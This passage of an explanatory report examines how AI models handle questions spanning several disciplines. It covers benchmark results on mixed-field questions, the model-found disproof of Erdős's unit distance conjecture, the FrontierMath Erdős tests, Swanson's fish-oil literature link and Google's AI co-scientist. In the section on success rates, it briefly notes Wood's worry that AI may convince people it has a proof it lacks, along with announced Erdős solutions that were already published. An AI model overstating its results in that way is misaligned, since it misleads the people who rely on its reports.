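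Two other categories concern inference. Some models drew conclusions stronger than the data allowed, for example by treating one preliminary experiment as proof. Others failed to combine separate observations. They judged each half of an answer option to be true without noticing that the halves contradicted each other, or studied one panel of a figure and ignored the limits set by the rest. This last failure is the closest to missing the smoke in the isolation room, although it can also happen within a single field.

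Failing to fit observations together may now be the best model's main weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro misread images in roughly 20 of every 100 questions and failed to fit observations together in about 11. Gemini 4 Argon misread images in about 8 and failed to fit observations together in about 14. These estimates multiply each model's error rate by the share of its errors with each label, so small differences mean little. They suggest that Google's newer model reads scientific images much better but is no better at fitting its observations together.

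Missing facts don't appear to hold the best models back. Han and colleagues gave eleven models web search, and gave all of them except Gemini 4 Argon a tool for running code, which they could use to crop and measure images. Every model's score rose, but the best models gained the least. Qwen3.8 Flash improved from 36.6% to 45.5%, Argon from 54.9% to 56.1%, and GPT-6 Astra only from 53.7% to 53.8%.

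Tools also caused new mistakes. Across the eleven models, reviewers attributed 708 corrected answers and 250 spoiled ones to tools. Nearly half of the corrections came from looking up a fact. Poor handling of evidence, such as trusting a web page over the experiment in front of the model, caused nearly half of the spoiled answers. Reviewers linked only five of Argon's 103 changed answers to the search tool, so most of its small gain was probably chance variation between two runs.

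### Answers without the image

Han and colleagues then asked the same questions without the images, and average accuracy fell from 35.5% to 21.0%. Models flagged the missing visual evidence and declined to answer in only 9.2% of 31,248 cases.

The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 51.2% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra noticed in about 48% of cases. Gemini 4 Argon noticed in only 0.8%, which is surprising because it had the lowest hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience. The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the two tests. AA-Omniscience encourages models to admit ignorance, whereas SEE asks for an answer and doesn't mention declining. A model that admits ignorance on one test may therefore not do so when a user simply asks a question.

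The 9.2% also understates how often models noticed that the image was missing, because Han and colleagues counted a response as an attempted answer if the model mentioned the missing image but guessed anyway. They add that an answer without an image isn't necessarily a hallucination, since the text may contain clues. Argon got 31.4% right from the text alone, even though the question writers had tried to remove every question that a model could answer without its image. Some of the remaining answers must therefore be possible to guess or infer.

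### Proposing a combination of fields

In research, the hard part is often noticing that ideas from two fields can be combined. *IDRBench* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 335 recent interdisciplinary papers. For each one, specialists identified at least two earlier papers from different disciplines whose ideas it combined. One of the 335, for example, draws on computer science and biology to make the diagnosis of children's brain tumours easier to explain.

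The test has three tasks. In the first, a model decides from a paper's title and abstract whether the paper is interdisciplinary. In the second, it reads the abstracts of two earlier papers and judges whether combining them would give a new and workable idea. If so, it writes an abstract for the new paper. In the third, it picks the most suitable paper to combine from a list of mostly unrelated ones.

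Shen and colleagues tested ten models and report that human experts confirmed the models could produce valid and useful ideas. But the models could not reliably tell whether fields were really integrated, and models designed for reasoning sometimes did worse. Such a model would be more useful to a researcher who can sort good suggestions from bad than to someone who relies on the model to do it.

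That second result depends on what counts as a bad pair. For each real pair in the second task, Shen and colleagues added about ten random pairs from different disciplines and labelled them all unpromising. When three people checked 70 of the random pairs, they judged about 5.8% to be plausible combinations. With 335 real pairs, there would be about 3,350 random ones, and at that rate nearly 200 of them would be plausible. A perfect judge would accept those too, and more than a third of its acceptances would be marked wrong. The 5.8% estimate rests on about four pairs, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

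This problem is difficult to avoid because the answer key includes only published combinations, while the most valuable suggestion would be one that nobody has tried. The papers date from November 2024 to October 2025, so newer models may also have been trained on them and could recognize a pair instead of working out that it is promising. To limit this, Shen and colleagues provide a method for building new versions of the test from later papers.

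### No human score to compare with

Neither XDomainBench nor SEE reports how people score on its questions. People probably find mixed questions harder too, since specialists did much worse on GPQA questions outside their own field, and a chemist answering a question that is half biology is partly outside theirs. The models' 32% on SEE's mixed questions would be an advantage over chemists and biologists working alone if they averaged 20%, but a large deficit against a chemist and a biologist working together if the pair scored 80%.

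In the results so far, models can answer some questions that span disciplines, but they get these right less often than single-discipline questions. The hospital planners should therefore expect a model to do worse on the fans and the fire alarm than its scores in medicine and engineering suggest. It is not yet known whether the lower scores come from the combination of fields, the number of steps or the subject matter. These averages also don't rule out an occasional striking success, such as the unit distance proof, in which an AI model used number theory to solve a geometry problem.

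A better test would start with questions that a model nearly always gets right. Researchers could ask the four questions about germs, smoke, fans and law separately, keep only the cases where the model answers all four correctly, and then ask how the fans should run. Failures on that last question would have little to do with missing knowledge. If a team of a physician, a fire engineer, a ventilation engineer and a lawyer answered the same question, researchers could also see whether the team notices the smoke more often than the model does.

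## Geometry solved with number theory: the unit distance proof

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model used algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers and fractions, to answer a question about points in a plane that had been open since 1946. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the proof, shortened it and commented on how the model found it. In explaining the model's success, some of the nine mathematicians emphasize its knowledge and others its patience, and one believes a team of experts would have succeeded too.

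### How often one distance can occur

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat sheet. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found a better grid with about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n increases, because log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly.

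He also proved an upper limit of about n^(3/2). Two circles of the same size cross at most twice, so any two points have at most two others that are one unit from both, which limits how many pairs can be one unit apart. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the limit to about n^(4/3), where it remains. For a million points, ignoring constant factors, that lowered the limit from a billion pairs to a hundred million.

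Erdős conjectured that the maximum was close to what his grid achieves, with an exponent that approaches 1 as n grows. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, thinks every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem. Most experts probably believed the conjecture. They had some indirect evidence for it, because a version of it holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

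### Erdős's grid

In a grid with whole-number coordinates, a move of one step across and two steps up has length √5, because 1² + 2² = 5. Eight moves have this length, since either coordinate can change by two while the other changes by one, and each change can be positive or negative. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 gives these moves length 1, so a point far from the edge has eight points at distance 1 instead of the usual four. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing explicit unit-distance lower-bound certificates*, works this out for a 23-by-23 grid. Its 529 points form 1,848 unit-distance pairs, compared with 1,012 in the ordinary grid of that size.

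Other distances do better still, because some integers are sums of two squares in many ways.

| Squared distance | Prime factors | Ways to write it as a sum of two squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

In a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of points, about 15.3 million pairs are √1,105 apart, compared with 2 million pairs of direct neighbours.

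The useful primes are those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each new prime doubles the number of moves, but it also multiplies the squared distance by 13, then 17, then 29, and the grid has to grow to fit the longer moves. Each doubling therefore requires more points than the one before. With k primes, the logarithm of the squared distance m is roughly k log k, so 2^k is only about m^(log 2/log log m), which gives the shrinking exponent.

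### The same primes in larger fields

Number theorists describe this grid with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Here 5 and 13 are no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Such primes are said to split. Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a number at distance √65 from zero. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime that splits adds another choice between two factors, which is why it doubles the number of moves.

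The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system made by adding the roots of an equation, here x² + 1 = 0, to the fractions. A field's degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its members. The Gaussian field has degree 2, because two fractions, a and b, specify a + bi. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime splits into 2f factors, or f pairs. Erdős stayed in one field and got more choices by adding ever larger primes. The model's proof keeps the same primes and gets more choices by using fields of ever higher degree, where each prime splits into more factors.

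The next step is to turn such a field back into points on a sheet. Each member of the field can be drawn as f points, one in each of f separate planes. The construction collects all members with a certain fixed denominator that lie within a fixed distance R of zero in every plane, and then keeps only their points in one plane. The proof uses CM fields, in which a member at distance 1 from zero in one plane is at distance 1 from zero in all of them. Adding such a member to another therefore moves the other's point by exactly one unit in every plane, and a point that started at least one unit inside the boundary at distance R stays within it.

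Suppose the construction gives n = A^f points, each with B^f partners on average, and that A and B stay the same as f grows. Each point then has n^ε partners on average, where ε = log B/log A. With the invented values A = 1,000 and B = 2, ε is about 0.1 for every f. Then f = 10 gives 10³⁰ points with about a thousand partners each, and f = 20 gives 10⁶⁰ points with about a million each. In Erdős's grid the corresponding exponent keeps shrinking as n grows, so any fixed ε above zero disproves his conjecture.

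The difficulty is getting B above 1. In these larger fields the factors of a prime are ideals, which stand in for numbers but don't always correspond to one. Ideals fall into classes, and dividing one ideal by another from the same class gives a number, up to a harmless factor. If there are k + 1 options for each of the f pairs, there are (k + 1)^f combinations. With h classes, at least one class contains at least (k + 1)^f/h of them, and these produce at least that many members at distance 1 from zero. But both h and the discriminant, which measures how far apart the field's integers lie, can grow with the field. If either grows too fast, it cancels the gain.

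A known result by Golod and Shafarevich prevents this. It supplies infinite sequences of fields, called class field towers, in which each field extends the last and the discriminants grow no faster than r^(2f) for some fixed number r. Other known results ensure that chosen primes split at every level of the tower. Since h is no larger than the discriminant, there are at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f members at distance 1. A large enough k then outweighs every other loss.

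Alon and colleagues' version uses only one splitting prime, 101. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, thought of this simplification after reading the model's proof, which used many primes with a single two-way choice for each. The model's proof was correct, but it had to balance the number of splitting primes against the discriminant, and the mathematicians call it unnecessarily subtle in retrospect.

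### From 1 + 10⁻³⁸ to 1.036

The model's proof shows that some fixed exponent above 1 works but gives no value for it. In the shortened version, k is about 7.6 × 10¹⁷, which makes the common denominator huge and the gain tiny, with an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) sharpened every step of the proof and obtained an exponent of 1.014. The factor n^0.014 is only about 25 for 10¹⁰⁰ points, but it is 10¹⁴ for 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points. The theorem covers arbitrarily large sets, though not every size. Emmerich then used computer optimization to choose the primes and obtained 1.0152, and a later version with more primes reached 1.031. He also mentions MathOverflow discussions that report values above 1.036. The upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3, so its true value remains unknown.

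Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, gives a "moderated yes" on whether mathematicians learned something new about the problem from the proof. He thinks the proof shows that number theory has much more to contribute to such questions than mathematicians suspected, but that it introduces no powerful geometric tools. According to Quanta Magazine, related techniques solved other important problems within days.

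### Four things a mathematician needed

Bloom lists four conditions a good mathematician would have had to meet to find the construction. The table shows them alongside what some of his co-authors say about themselves.

| Condition | The co-authors' own experience |
| --- | --- |
| Spend significant time on the conjecture | Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, both number theorists, had never come across it |
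| Seriously try to disprove it | Timothy Gowers had thought about it a little, but never about disproving it |
| Spend significant time on constructions from other number fields | Jacob Tsimerman started on this and gave up |
| Know enough class field theory to see that existing results finish the job | Gowers lacked the background. Daniel Litt had it, but little experience with the problem |

Only the last condition directly concerns knowledge of a second field. The others concern having time and being willing to spend it on an idea that will probably fail. Bloom writes that the model had both "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery.

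Breadth of knowledge still helps explain why so few people met all four conditions. Many people who cared about the problem didn't know the number theory, and several who knew the number theory had barely heard of the problem. Litt concludes from cases like this one that incentives to specialize may have kept mathematicians from finding some good results. His other explanation is that people had settled on a wrong belief about the answer. A model willing to doubt Erdős would have overcome that obstacle even if it knew no more than a geometer, but it wouldn't have known about the towers.

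The two fields were also less separate than they look. Well before 2026, other mathematicians had used infinite class field towers in two partly geometric problems, building error-correcting codes and packing spheres densely. But those problems are naturally high-dimensional, while the points here lie in a plane, so using a high-dimensional lattice was less obvious.

### Patience as a rival explanation

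Tsimerman's experience is the best evidence that knowledge wasn't enough, because he had the relevant knowledge and was looking in almost the right place. Another mathematician, Boris Alexeev, had suggested looking for a counterexample among number fields, and Tsimerman briefly tried families of fields whose degree stayed bounded. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a lot of time. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can explore such difficult approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed, though he adds that this is not yet robustly true.

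Sawin explains why the approach looked unpromising. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose another fixed field and let the region of points grow, but this gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field one picks. A mathematician who tried several fields would see no improvement and no reason to try a whole sequence of them. The gain appears only if the size of the region stays fixed while the field's degree grows. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that few people would follow such a tedious path without some hint of success, and that trial and error doesn't burden a language model in the same way.

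The model's chain of thought, the text it wrote while working, contains evidence for both explanations. Shankar reports that the model went quickly through ideas from a wide range of mathematics, and that most of them were attempts to build a counterexample. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. Trying many ideas takes persistence, but it also takes knowledge of the fields they come from. OpenAI published an abridged version of this text, and Gowers cautions that the model may do much more at each step than it writes down.

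Gowers measures the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, an early hint might be "Look for a counterexample". The only alternative is to look for a proof, so this hint takes one bit of information, but Gowers would count it as worth more because almost nobody expected a counterexample. A later hint, suggested by Sawin, is to try fields of increasing degree with prime ideals of bounded size. Gowers has the impression that the full series is fairly short, because an expert would already know much of what the proof needs or could look it up in the existing literature.

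Someone with no hints can instead try every possible series of them. A series of k bits has 2^k possibilities, so 10 bits means 1,024 attempts and 40 bits means about a trillion. A patient system can therefore do without a short series of hints but not a long one. Each attempt still requires expert-level work in whichever field the hint leads to. On this account, breadth and patience each make the other more useful, so neither deserves all the credit.

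Gowers describes the model's knowledge of mathematics as encyclopaedic and says it needs to manage its time much less carefully than people do. He suspects that AI has a distinct advantage on certain styles of problem, as long as the proofs are not too complex. He first misunderstood the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. He also expects AI to soon solve many problems that will be harder to explain away.

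### The team that nobody assembled

Wood believes that experts like the nine authors would have found a counterexample themselves if they had come together a month earlier to look for one, and had worked on it for about as long as they later spent studying the model's solution. If she is right, the model was no more capable than a team with the right mix of specialists.

Her claim deserves weight because she understands the proof in detail, and because the group included a leading combinatorialist and several number theorists who simplified the argument soon after seeing it. Tsimerman had also come close already, working alone and only briefly. But nobody can test the claim now, because everyone qualified has heard the answer. Tsimerman also warns that it is tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

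The imagined team also starts with help the model didn't have. Wood supposes that its members set out to find a counterexample, which gives them Gowers's first hint and meets two of Bloom's four conditions. Choosing number theorists for the team gives them much of the rest. She acknowledges that without the model's claimed proof, nobody had a particular reason to look for a counterexample or assemble such a group, or any reason to think the experts would have agreed to join.

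Suppose mathematics has 60 fields. An organizer who knows only that a geometry problem needs help from one other field has 59 kinds of specialist to choose from, and has to choose again for every other open problem. Picking the right one is a large part of the discovery. A single model that covers all 60 fields avoids this step, and running it on one more problem takes few resources compared with the time of nine leading mathematicians. Even if a team could have combined the fields in this case, the model's breadth may have made the combination practical to try.

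The measured advantage is over individual mathematicians, many of them excellent, who tried for nearly 80 years to solve the problem and failed. No team of the kind Wood describes ever competed with the model. This is also only one problem, and it became famous because the model solved it, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do on the next one.

People also contributed to the current result. The model produced the mathematics in one go, but researchers at OpenAI used the company's Codex software to improve the presentation. Mathematicians supplied the explicit exponent and the short version of the proof. Wood adds that the model's paper failed to cite closely related earlier work. If a person had written it, readers would assume that the author didn't know that work. But a model has in some sense read all of it, so readers can't tell how much the model rediscovered and how much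 it recalled.

### A second model, offline

A team at Google Research later had another system work on the same problem. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes the software, which organizes many copies of a model into a research process. Some copies propose strategies, others try to refute them, and others merge the surviving ideas, keeping the objections attached. The software also records failed approaches so that later rounds don't repeat them.

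The team ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft that used towers of number fields and, according to Lin and colleagues, had the same central architecture as OpenAI's proof. This suggests that more than one company's model had the necessary knowledge.

The run took place after OpenAI had announced its result. The system couldn't look up the proof because the internet was off, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before the proof did, so the model probably hadn't learned the proof in training. But the researchers knew that the problem was solvable and that a long search was worthwhile, which is useful information. Similarly, thezvi writes of later results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that other models could solve some of the same problems once people knew which ones to try. Lin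 and colleagues also describe their draft only as "pursuing" a bound with an explicit exponent, and they don't report that anyone verified it or say how many runs failed.

The same paper has better evidence on patience. On TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% when asked directly and 54.0% inside Colosseum. The model was the same in both cases, so the 24-point gain came from more attempts, criticism and revision, not from broader knowledge. An automated grader with access to the published proofs judged the answers. It had agreed with experts on more than 90% of a separate set, so its errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

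### How often such attempts succeed

Wood also objects that the result "does not show us all the times AI has claimed to have a proof" and been wrong. She thinks it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published (SiliconANGLE, 2026). After OpenAI announced ten further results in August 2026, one of its researchers, Noam Brown, acknowledged that it had also failed on other major problems. The company didn't say how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

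A test with a fixed list of problems avoids this. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and important enough that a person's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

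A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. With so few successes, Astra's 3% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. These attempts don't count towards its score.

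| Subject of the conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of the sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Graphs that must contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
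| Possible growth rates in graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Including these failures, the five solutions cost more than $220,000. Some conjectures were solved only on a repeated or more expensive attempt, but for most of the list a few more tries made no difference. Three of the five results are proofs, so Gowers's relief that AI had only found a counterexample may not last. Bloom and other experts still have to work out how many new ideas the proofs contain.

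The score probably understates what models can do in mathematics. Bloom chose from problems that AI had already tried and failed to solve, which excludes successes such as the unit distance proof. Humanity's Last Exam was filtered in a similar way. The Lean requirement is also demanding. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. A model that found the same proof during this test might well have run out of money before it could submit it.

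In the test, the models could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom mention that in a similar test, on conjectures about number sequences, access to such a library made no difference to accuracy. Either the models already knew what they needed or they couldn't find the relevant papers.

More problems on the list have since been solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. This is not a model's score, because it includes solutions found with or without AI and under any budget. Many of the solutions come from a set of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released that month. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that an unreleased model wrote them after trying about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. OpenAI has since withdrawn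 three of the manuscripts.

The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. The success rate is about 9% if each family counts as one success, and about 18% if each manuscript does. Both figures are rough, because a manuscript need not correspond to one problem on the original list. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* also gives the figure of 4,000 problems and notes that the papers had not yet been peer reviewed. Errors found later would lower the rate. Even so, it is far higher than anyone could have inferred from one success in May, though the model failed on most of the problems it tried.

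### A combination that experts could check

As branches of mathematics, algebraic number theory and discrete geometry use the same kind of argument, and an expert can tell whether a proof is correct by reading it. Litt quickly convinced himself that the model's proof was correct. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks that the checking went smoothly because the digested argument is only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to verify a longer one.

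A system's patience is useful if the system, or someone else, can recognize the one idea that works among thousands that fail. With a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but this is much less work than checking the argument. In laboratory science, researchers may have to wait for an experiment to check a proposed link between two fields. The planners of the hospital's isolation room have a similar problem, because no software can certify that a fan schedule is safe for the patients, works in a fire and complies with the law.

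## Finding links between separate scientific literatures

People searched libraries for links between two areas of medicine or biology long before language models existed. Their experience suggests what a model that has read both literatures might find, and how much work would remain.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that scientific papers contain "undiscovered public knowledge". Suppose one group of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. If nobody reads both groups, nobody notices that A might affect C, even though the evidence is already published.

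In Swanson's example, A was fish oil, B was three properties of the blood and its vessels, and C was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress narrows the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes until the skin turns white or blue.

| B | Papers on fish oil | Papers on Raynaud's syndrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thickness of the blood | Fish oil lowers it | Patients often have thick blood |
| Clumping of platelets, the cells that start clots | Fish oil reduces it | Patients' platelets often clump easily |
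| Tightening of blood vessels | Fish oil reduces it | It causes the attacks |

Swanson found a few dozen relevant papers on fish oil and a few dozen on Raynaud's syndrome. The two groups almost never cited each other, and he found none that suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil. He made the suggestion himself, though he was not a physician.

The idea that fish oil would reduce the attacks was plausible but far from certain. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might accompany the attacks without causing them. If each of the three routes from fish oil to fewer attacks had an independent 30% chance of working, the probability that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The probability would be lower if a single problem could block all three routes, such as patients absorbing too little of the oil.

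*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a controlled trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil capsules. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which oil they were taking. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not for those who had it as part of another disease. Swanson's prediction therefore held for some patients in one small trial, and fish oil has not become a standard treatment.

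The doctors' stated reason for the trial was that the fatty acids in fish oil help blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. This reasoning is close to one of Swanson's routes, so specialists may have reached the idea without him.

Swanson later linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven routes. He and Neil Smalheiser developed a program, Arrowsmith, that lists the terms two sets of papers have in common. A person still had to read the list and decide which terms were meaningful. A language model can do some of that reading because it can tell whether a sentence describes fish oil raising or lowering something.

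### More fields, many more pairs

The economist Robin Hanson made a broader version of the argument in 2026. He writes that most of his contributions came from applying the tools of one field to the problems of another, and that he has become more productive with age because each new field adds more places to do this. Someone who knows N fields has N(N − 1)/2 pairs in which to look for links.

A person who had mastered 20 fields could examine 190 pairs of fields for links. A model that knew all 285 disciplines in *SuperGPQA* would know about 14 times as many fields, but it could examine 40,470 pairs, or 213 times as many.

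Hanson blames academic institutions for leaving so many pairs unexplored. Organizers of a conference on two fields tend to invite the most prestigious people from each and pass over less prestigious people who work on both. Scholars may also reject the expert version of another field's idea because they know only the simplified version. As a result, he thinks, people in different fields hold beliefs that contradict each other. He proposes having language models compare distant fields, look for contradictions, replace them with more consistent views, and repeat. He concedes that models may not reason well enough yet.

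The formula counts all possible pairs of fields, but many pairs may have no useful links. If every field had useful links with only ten others, 20 fields could have at most 100 linked pairs, and 285 fields could have at most 1,425. The model's advantage over the human polymath would then be about 14 to 1, the same as its advantage in the number of fields.

People could, in principle, also cover all the pairs. If 285 specialists met one another in pairs for an hour each, everyone would finish after 285 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time meetings. Nobody organizes this, and an hour is too short to explain a field. A pair of fields is also far too large a unit for a search. Swanson's link joined particular findings, and two fields with 10,000 papers each give 100 million pairs of papers with one from each field.

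### The cost of checking

Each proposed link takes someone time to check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model proposes ten links for each of the 40,470 pairs, one proposal in a thousand is true and new, and an expert needs two hours to judge each one. Suppose also that a quick automatic screen could keep 80% of the good proposals and only 5% of the bad ones.

| | No screen | With the screen |
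| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals to check | 404,700 | about 20,500 |
| True new links among them | 405 | 324 |
| Expert hours | 809,400 | about 41,000 |
| Hours per true new link | 2,000 | 127 |

The screen would cut the work from about 450 years of one expert's time to about 23, which a medium-sized research institute could do in one year. But an expert's opinion doesn't settle whether a medical link is real. If each surviving proposal needed a $10,000 experiment, the experiments would cost about $205 million, or more than $600,000 for each true link.

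A single experiment may not settle it either. A clinical trial with the usual statistical threshold lets through about 5% of useless treatments, as the imaginary screen does. If researchers ran one trial for each of the original proposals, and the trials detected 80% of the treatments that worked, only about one positive result in 63 would be real. If good reasons for expecting a link raised the chance of success before the trial to 30%, about 87% of positive results would be real.

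So a model that produces a few well-supported proposals is more useful than one that lists everything. Choosing them well is also difficult. On IDRBench, models could not reliably tell whether fields were really integrated. A model might also borrow a simplified version of another field's result and leave out the conditions under which it holds, a mistake that only an expert in that field is likely to catch.

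### Why had models found so little?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei in 2023 why models that had memorized so much human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice when two papers together suggested a cure. Connecting papers this way is nearly Swanson's method, but Patel expected a system that had read both papers to do it unprompted. The unit distance proof is now a clear exception in mathematics, but his question still applies to other sciences.

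The writer Scott Alexander answered that people don't notice everything their knowledge implies either. A connection often looks obvious only after someone has pointed it out. This is true but explains less than it seems to, because most doctors who treated Raynaud's syndrome had probably never read the papers on fish oil, whereas a model may have trained on papers about both subjects.

Gwern Branwen's essay *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) argues that language models miss such links because of how they run. A person's mind wanders between tasks and sometimes connects two memories. A language model runs only when prompted, and a prompt about Raynaud's syndrome is unlikely to lead it to consider fish. Branwen suggests a program that repeatedly draws random pairs of concepts, has one model look for a link and has another reject the dull ones. The program would save the remaining ideas in its memory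 so that it could combine them with others. He accepts that nearly all of this computation would be wasted.

Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, doubts that reading is enough. She argues that real discoveries require data from telescopes, medical imagers and other instruments, which language models mostly don't train on. She reports that, in small and medium-sized tests, a model of fluids did better at aerodynamics or astrophysics after training on simulations of oceans or biological fluids. But fluids in different fields obey the same equations, so the result is weaker evidence about fields with less in common. Ho founded Polymathic AI, a research group that builds such models.

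Ho says nobody has a rigorous measure of how much knowledge a model carries from one field to another. The obvious test is to train one model on field A and then on field B, train another on field B alone with the same amount of computing, and compare their results in B. Repeating this for thousands of pairs of fields would be expensive.

If Branwen is right, existing models should find many more links once someone pays for the search, whereas if Ho is right, a longer search through the same papers will soon stop finding new ones. Swanson proposed fish oil without using any instruments, so literature alone can sometimes suggest a good experiment, but he could not have learned from it that only some patients would benefit. Another possibility is that models had already suggested some good links to users who had no means of testing them.

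### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a system built on Gemini 2.0. It works rather like Branwen's program, except that a scientist chooses the goal. Some copies of the model search the literature and propose hypotheses, and others criticize them. The hypotheses then compete in pairs and are rated as chess players are, and further copies combine and improve the winners. Scientists tested some of the system's proposals in the laboratory.

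For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the system suggested existing compounds that might work as treatments. Experts picked several from its list to test, and some slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. One was KIRA6, an experimental compound that, according to Google, had no earlier evidence of working against this cancer. This is an early result, since many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients.

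Gary Peltz of Stanford University used the system to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. It proposed three kinds of drug that alter how cells switch their genes on and off. Peltz's team tested them on miniature livers grown from human cells and published the results later in 2025. Two of the three kinds reduced scarring, and one of these included a drug already approved for a type of lymphoma. Two drugs Peltz had chosen himself did not work.

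This is a rare direct comparison between a model and a specialist, but a very small one. If two of five drugs work, the model's three picks would include both 30% of the time by chance. The ideas were also not entirely new. A 2015 paper had proposed targeting the protein BRD4, one of the two successful targets, to treat liver fibrosis. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that all the drugs were already well known to act against scarring.

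The best-known test concerned bacteria. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by using parts of viruses. Nearly identical pieces turn up in quite different species, and the group had spent years finding out how this happens. The pieces build their own shells but can take their tails from many different viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a virus can enter, so using different tails lets the pieces reach new species.

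The group had not yet published this explanation when it gave the co-scientist a short description of the problem. Two days later, the same explanation was at the top of the system's list. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not. *Cell* published the group's experiments and an account of the AI test in September 2025.

However, the co-scientist had a 2023 paper by Penadés's group whose title already said that these pieces of DNA steal viruses' tails to spread. Biologists also knew that tails determine which bacteria a virus infects. The remaining step was to suppose that the stolen tails could come from viruses of other species. Penadés has said that everything was already published, but in separate pieces.

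This makes it a fair example of Swanson's method, with published parts and an unpublished conclusion. The step was short, but the scientists who wrote the 2023 paper hadn't found it quickly, and Penadés told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years. The popular comparison of two days with a decade is misleading, because the model produced a guess in two days, while the scientists' years included the experiments that showed it was right. The scientists had also chosen a problem that had a good answer, and they could recognize that answer in a list because they already knew it.

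### The enzyme system that Anthropic announced

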